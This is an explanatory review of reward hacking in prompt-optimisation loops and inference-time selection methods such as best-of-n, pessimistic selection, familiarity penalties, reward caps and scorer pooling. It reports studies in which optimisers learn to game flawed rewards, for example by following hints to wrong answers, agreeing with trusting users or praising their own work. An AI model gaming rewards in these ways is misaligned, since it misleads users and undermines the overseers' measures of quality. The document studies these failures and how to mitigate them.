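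A prompt loop can be effective without an elaborate search. In *Naive Prompt Optimization*, Chang and Chen (2026) repeatedly revise a single prompt using a teacher model that reads feedback from rollouts. Their method performed about as well as GEPA or better, with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. GRPO did better on some interactive games. The optimised prompts also gave similar improvements when used unchanged with other models, especially those from the same family. An exploit saved in a prompt might transfer as easily, though they did not test this.

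### When the prompt loop is the weaker optimiser

Prompt loops can also fail to improve the score. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA started from a defective prompt and lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 23.81% to 13.50%. Another prompt optimiser reached 87.57% from the same start, so a large improvement was possible. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompt for a telecom customer-service benchmark scored 17.5%, below the unoptimised baseline, when GEPA had no separate validation set.

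The task also matters. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, separate the variation in reward into differences between prompts and random differences between responses to the same prompt. If a developer tests each prompt on m responses, the variance of the measured averages is

σ²(prompts) + σ²(responses) / m

The optimiser can learn from the first term, but the second is noise. With a standard deviation of 1 between responses and m = 20, the noise in each average has a standard deviation of about 0.22. A prompt that is truly better by 0.1 would be hard to recognise, whereas an exploit that adds a point to most answers would stand out. A loop can therefore miss small, genuine improvements and still find a large exploit.

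*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* compared prompt optimisation with reinforcement learning under the same flawed rewards. One setting used multiple-choice questions, half of which included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint. The other two settings rewarded agreement with trusting users and uncritical self-assessment. Both GEPA, the prompt optimiser, and reinforcement learning learned to hack the rewards, but the paper reports that in two of the three settings no optimised prompt reached the reward that reinforcement learning obtained.

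Biddulph and Carroll then showed GEPA example answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning, which partly closed the gap. At least some of the gap must therefore have arisen because GEPA failed to find high-reward strategies, not because a prompt couldn't express them.

### Safer method or weaker optimiser

A prompt loop that hacks a reward less than training does may be avoiding exploits while still finding real improvements, or it may be optimising less overall. A developer who only needs a weaker optimiser could instead stop training early. The protection a weak optimiser provides can also disappear when the developer switches to a better teacher model.

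To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare true reward at the same proxy reward. Suppose a prompt loop raises the proxy reward from 5 to 6, while training raises it to 8 but ends with a lower true reward than the loop. Researchers would then compare the loop with an earlier checkpoint from training that also scored 6. If their true rewards are equal, the loop was only a weaker optimiser, but if the loop's is higher, it reached that score with less exploitation of the proxy.

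Wahi's toy model with five outputs shows how much this can change the conclusion. Besides bounded conditioning, which stands for a limited prompt, it includes a flexible method that stands for weight training. The flexible method gives output i a probability proportional to

p₀(i) · exp(λ · R̂(i))

where p₀ is the base probability, R̂ is the proxy reward, and λ sets the strength of optimisation, up to 20. Under proxy A, which overrates two rare outputs, the formulas give these results:

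| Method | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded conditioning, full budget | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Flexible method, λ = 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Flexible method, λ ≈ 6.2 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-9 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

At the same proxy reward, bounded conditioning has the lowest true reward of the three methods, although at full strength it looks safer than the flexible method, with a true reward of 0.60 against 0.40. It can only shift the outputs in one fixed direction, so making the best output more likely also makes the overrated ones more likely. Bounded conditioning also does worse than the flexible method under Proxy B, which overrates a common output, with a true reward of 0.04 against 0.19 at a proxy reward of 0.87. Wahi chose the direction of the shift for illustration, and a different one could reverse the result.

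No study appears to have made this comparison for a real prompt-construction loop. Liu and colleagues count loopholes but do not report a separate true reward. Biddulph and Carroll compare prompts and trained models that hack at similar rates to see whether the prompt or the model's written reasoning describes the exploit more often.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks both reward and correctness on questions about charts, which is close to the right measure, but it covers only training. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, reward rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold. The gain in accuracy per unit of reward was 0.172, compared with 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that depended on the answer itself.

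This ratio would still not be enough to compare a loop with a trained model, because it depends on where each method stops. In the stale bread example, going from one sample to two gains 0.8 points of true reward for 1.7 points of proxy reward, a ratio of 0.47. Going from one to four gives a ratio of −0.33, although the method and the reward model are the same. Researchers would need to record both rewards throughout each run and compare the methods where their proxy rewards overlap. They would also need to measure the proxy reward on fresh outputs, because the search inflates the scores of the outputs it selects.

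Gao, Schulman and Hilton did compare best-of-n, which leaves the weights unchanged, with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n at first had the higher gold (true) reward at the same proxy reward, but reinforcement learning later reached the higher peak.

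## Limits on the reward and on selection

A prompt loop may optimise more weakly than training does, but it still optimises the same flawed scores. A developer can also reduce the resulting harm by changing how much a high score counts or how a method selects among scored outputs. A cap on rounds needs only a counter, while these changes need more, such as extra samples, access to the reward model's internals, or some true rewards.

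### Coverage and the cost of drawing more answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse why best-of-n gets worse as n grows. They measure the reward model's error, ε, by squaring the difference between proxy and true reward, averaging over the answers the base model normally writes, and taking the square root. A second quantity, coverage, describes how readily the base model produces good answers. For a target policy π* that a method tries to match, the coverage coefficient is

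C = Σ π*(y | x) · [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

C is how many times more likely an answer is under the target than under the base model, averaged over the target's answers. If the target always gives one answer and the base model gives it 10% of the time, C is 10. A smaller C means better coverage.

With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the true reward of best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most about

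C/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks with n because a larger batch is more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by up to n and the average error by up to √n. With ε = 0.05, the second term is 0.11 at n = 5, 0.5 at n = 100, and 1 at n = 400, which is the whole reward scale.

This formula is an upper limit, but Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the shortfall grows with √n. Even with the best choice of n, the shortfall can be as large as about ε^(2/3), while the best possible guarantee for any method is about ε√C. For ε = 0.001 and a small C, these values are roughly 0.01 and 0.001.

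### Pessimistic selection

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces "return the highest score" with a random choice that favours high scores only up to a point. It aims to return each answer with probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · max(0, (R(x, y) − λ) / β)

The developer sets β, and larger values make the choice more cautious. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws N answers from the base model and scores them.
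2. It finds the λ for which the weights, max(0, (R − λ)/β), average 1 over these answers.
3. It goes through a batch of answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. It returns the first answer it accepts, or one extra draw if it accepts none.

In the stale bread example, the proxy rewards for answers A, B, C and D are 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the base model writes the four answers equally often and β is 2, then λ is 3.33. The method never returns A, and returns B, C and D with probabilities of 8%, 33% and 58%. The average true reward is 5.75. If β is 0.5, the method always returns D, and the average true reward falls to 4.

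Drawing more answers does not change these probabilities, because β limits the weight of any answer. Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is large enough for the chosen β, the shortfall is at most about

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. The guarantee does not depend on N. Performance that starts above the guaranteed level can still fall as N grows, but not below that level. The best β is ε/√C, which a developer can calculate only if they know both the reward model's error and the coverage. In some cases, no strength of KL penalty achieves the same guarantee.

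The guarantee depends on errors being small on ordinary outputs. In Wahi's five-output model, the average error over the base model's outputs (ε) is 0.13 for proxy A, which overrates rare outputs, and 0.64 for proxy B, which overrates the most common one. With β set to ε/√C and the best output as the target, InferenceTimePessimism raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.75 under proxy A but lowers it to 0.20 under proxy B.

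In experiments, Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-8,192 on questions with checkable answers. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy, relative to the base model, for Mistral-7B on GSM8K:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12.1 | +4.2 |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5 | +25.4 |
| Llama-RM | +58.3 | +57.3 |
| ARMO-RM | +63.7 | +53.2 |

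Pessimism prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and gave up part of the gain with the strongest. Many differences across their other tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it uses the best β they found but does not tune n. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n performed about as well as pessimism. They suggest this is because their tasks count every answer as either right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in that setting.

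### Penalising unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it holds back every unusual answer, including good ones. The paper's method, caution, instead lowers each answer's score according to how atypical the answer appears as an input to the reward model.

A reward model converts text into internal features, which are lists of numbers, before it calculates a score. Yu and colleagues train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce these features on typical answers from the base model. The predictor should do well on similar answers and badly on unusual ones, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Best-of-n then uses the adjusted score

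R(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where T is the reward model's features, P is the predictor's version of them, and λ here sets the strength of the penalty. The name reverses "curiosity", a technique in reinforcement learning that rewards the same kind of prediction error to encourage exploration.

They trained the predictor without labels, on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's answers to GSM8K training questions. They tested it on new GSM8K questions, harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The proxy reward came from OASST. Each cell gives the highest percentage accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

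| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the caution penalty removed most of the decline and reached a higher peak. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer would have worked better. Combining the reward model with the penalty still lost 7.5 points on BIG-Bench Hard because the reward model was unreliable there. A stronger penalty might have helped, but a developer would need true rewards to find out.

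A larger predictor reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but gave lower final accuracy, probably because it had learned to reproduce the features of unusual answers too. When Yu and colleagues replaced these features with those of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution. They prove that caution outperforms best-of-n, but only in a simplified setting with a linear reward.

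In one of their examples, the problem was to find how much Raymond's laundry differs from David's, given that Raymond does half as much as Sarah. One long answer used half of David's amount instead and arrived at 50 pounds, when the correct difference is 100. The reward model ranked this answer first among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th. Yu and colleagues attribute the high penalty to the missing answer format, not to the arithmetic, so a wrong answer in the usual format could have escaped it. Answer D in the bread example might escape it too, because language models often write long, confident explanations.

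### Bounded rewards

A simpler limit is a maximum reward, so that an extreme score counts no more than a good one. If a developer caps the bread scores at 6, C and D tie. Choosing between them at random gives an average true reward of 6.5, compared with 4 for D. A cap of 8 would change nothing, so the developer needs some idea of where the misleading scores begin.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* tests such bounds with ARGS, a method that steers a frozen model one token at a time. ARGS takes the most likely next tokens, scores the unfinished answer with each one added, and chooses the token with the highest value of

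log π₀(token) + k · R

where k is the reward strength. The experiment ran ARGS on Qwen3-8B with 1,000 test prompts, at strengths from 0.5 to 2. GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with unsteered answers from the same model. The measure was the win-tie rate, the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered ones.

At a strength of 0.5, there was no sign of reward hacking. At higher strengths with no limit on the reward, the average proxy reward rose, but the win-tie rate fell below 40%. Limiting the reward to at most 5 or 2 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win-tie rate. With the limit at 2, reward hacking did not appear even at high strength. This evidence comes from a second proxy rather than human ratings.

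The bound works because ARGS weighs the reward against the base model's probabilities. If rewards lie between 0 and 2 and k is 2, the reward can add at most 4 to a token's value. A token can then overtake another only if its probability under the base model is at least 1/55 of the other's. More generally, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* proves that the KL divergence from the base model is at most proportional to k times the bound. The proof does not fully cover the experiment, because it assumes that rewards cannot be negative and the experiment limited only high rewards.

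A bound can also remove useful differences between good answers. In one test with Controlled Decoding, a related method that predicts the final reward from a partial answer, adding a bound lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96. The unsteered model scored 2.95, so the bound removed almost all the gain from steering. With ARGS in the same setting, the bound raised the reward slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29.

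To keep more of the gain, the paper's method reshapes the reward with an S-shaped curve that separates answers above a threshold from those below it. It calculates the threshold for each prompt from sampled answers. Reshaping raised the average reward to 3.37 with Controlled Decoding and 3.40 with ARGS. However, the calculation assumes the reward model correctly represents what the user wants. If the reward model overrates confident answers, reshaping can push the outputs towards them more effectively.

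### Combining scorers that make different errors

A developer can also combine several scorers so that one scorer's errors matter less. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues call their method a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. It gives each answer the combined score

ω₁s₁(x, y) + ω₂s₂(x, y) + … + ωₘsₘ(x, y)

where each s is either a reward model's score or the log-probability that a language model gives the answer, and each ω is a weight. To set the weights, the developer samples answers to a set of calibration prompts and obtains a true reward for each. The algorithm starts with equal weights and repeatedly adjusts them to increase the average true reward of the answers that SLOP would select.

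The algorithm can give a reward model a negative weight. In a test on multiple-choice science questions, Wang and colleagues paired an image-and-text model with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they controlled. When the reward model was right less often than random guessing, the algorithm gave it a negative weight and counted its preference for an answer as evidence against that answer. When they ruled out negative weights, the algorithm ignored the reward model.

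Additional scorers help less when their errors coincide. Wang and colleagues show this for questions with two possible answers, where m equally good scorers have normally distributed evidence and every pair has correlation η. The best combination has an accuracy of

Φ(√(m / (σ²(1 + η(m − 1)))))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal value falls below its argument, and σ measures how noisy each scorer is. With σ = 1, the formula gives:

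| Correlation between scorers | 1 scorer | 4 scorers | 10 scorers | Unlimited scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 98% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging even an unlimited number of them improves accuracy by only about one percentage point. Reward models trained on similar comparisons may share a bias towards long or confident answers, and averaging their scores would preserve it.

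On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues combined the log-probabilities of four language models, using 200 questions for calibration and 1,119 others for evaluation. When Gemma-3-1B generated the answers, its accuracy was 43.7%. The best version of best-of-n reached 59.4%, and selecting the answer with the highest SLOP score reached 62.8%. Selection with equal weights, without calibration, reached 55.5%. The algorithm gave by far the largest weight to Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, and almost none to Gemma, so much of the gain probably came from using a better model to select answers. When Phi-3.5-mini generated the answers, SLOP reached 84.3% and best-of-n 84.5%.

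Wang and colleagues also calculated the weights directly from the scorers' estimated averages and correlations. For Gemma this gave 43.4%, slightly worse than no selection. They suspect the calculation was unstable, because small errors in these estimates can produce large errors in the weights when scores are highly correlated.

### Adding these limits to a prompt loop

None of these four papers tests its method inside a prompt-construction loop:

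| Limit | What the developer needs | Where the experiments tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on rounds | A counter | Prompt loops |
| InferenceTimePessimism | Enough samples per prompt and a suitable β | Independent sampling |
| Caution | The reward model's features and typical answers | Independent sampling |
| Bounded reward | A suitable bound | Token-by-token decoding |
| SLOP | Several scorers and some true rewards | Independent sampling |

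The cap's advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, because choosing a good cap requires true rewards, which HedgeTune also needs. Choosing a good β, penalty strength or reward bound requires them too.

A developer could apply each limit where the loop chooses outputs for the next prompt, where it returns a final answer, or both. None of the four papers tests these combinations, so what follows about them is based only on reasoning.

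InferenceTimePessimism could replace the rule of taking the highest-scoring answer from each new batch. For rewards between 0 and 1, its guarantee requires the number of answers, N, to be larger than about 1/β. With β = 0.05, that is at least 20 answers, while TPO draws five by default. Like HedgeTune's calibration, the guarantee applies only to one fixed prompt. If a rewritten prompt made an exploit common, the method would treat that exploit as ordinary.

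**Caution** could adjust every score before it enters the cache. This would help in a loop because the predictor can keep comparing answers with those to the original prompt, however many rounds have passed. The developer should not retrain the predictor on answers from later rounds, because that would make an exploit in those answers look familiar. But a real improvement, such as a clearer structure, could also look unfamiliar. Caution also needs the reward model's internal features, which are unavailable from a judge that returns only scores and text.

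**A bounded reward** would have much less effect in TPO than in ARGS, because TPO uses only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers and has no base-model probability to weigh against the reward. A bound would matter only when several answers reached it and tied. In principle, the S-shaped curve would not create ties, because it preserves the order of the scores. A bound could do more in a loop that prints scores in the prompt. The largest score appears in Kaneko and Baldwin's limit on a single update, so lowering it tightens that limit in their simplified model.

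SLOP could replace the reward model in any loop that ranks its own outputs. The developer would need to calibrate it on answers from both the first and later rounds, because scorers that disagree about ordinary answers may still all overrate the answers that a rewritten prompt produces.

All four methods act on scores, so they leave the written feedback unchanged. In TPO, they could change which two answers the language model compares, but not how it explains the difference. If a judge writes the critique, bounding its score will not stop it from recommending a more confident tone. Keeping separate histories for the author and the judge addresses a different problem, the inflation caused by shared context.

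### When a held-out scorer stops being independent

A developer can check for reward hacking by keeping one scorer out of the loop. If the loop optimises scorer A, the developer looks at scorer B after each round and stops if A's score rises while B's falls. B can reveal an exploit at this point because nothing in the loop has selected for B's errors.

The two scorers need to make different errors. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* measured how often public reward models agree, using ten answers to each of 300 prompts. UltraRM and Skywork-Qwen disagreed on 40.3% of pairs and chose the same best answer for only 19.7% of prompts, compared with 10% expected by chance. For UltraRM and Skywork-Llama, the best answer matched on 35.7% of prompts. Low agreement makes a scorer more useful as a check only if the disagreements reflect different errors, since two reward models can score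 tone differently and still both overrate long answers.

B was supposed to detect the winner's curse, but its scores are subject to it too once the developer uses them to choose which version to keep. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a prompt, and B's scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The version with the highest B score will appear about 3.7 points better than average, although it is no better.

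New test questions can reduce this random error but not a fixed bias. Suppose the nightly job that rewrites a saved prompt now keeps each new version only if B's score does not fall. If 5% of new versions contain an exploit that B also overrates, there is a 79% chance that at least one appears within 30 nights. That version will tend to pass the check, and later versions will build on it. The loop does not receive B's scores, but the check determines which prompts survive, so over time the system optimises B as well as A.

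The more often a developer reuses B's score, the more room there is to select for B's errors. There is little room in a single run with two rounds, because B can choose among only three sets of outputs. Over many runs, the developer should treat B's score as part of what the system optimises, even if B still gives useful warnings. To estimate final quality, the developer needs a measure that has played no part in earlier decisions, applied to inputs the loop has not used. Wang and colleagues follow this principle by keeping their calibration and evaluation questions separate. If they recalibrated after every disappointing evaluation, the evaluation questions would gradually become calibration questions too. Human ratings lose their independence in the same way if a developer consults the same raters after every run and keeps whichever prompt they like best.
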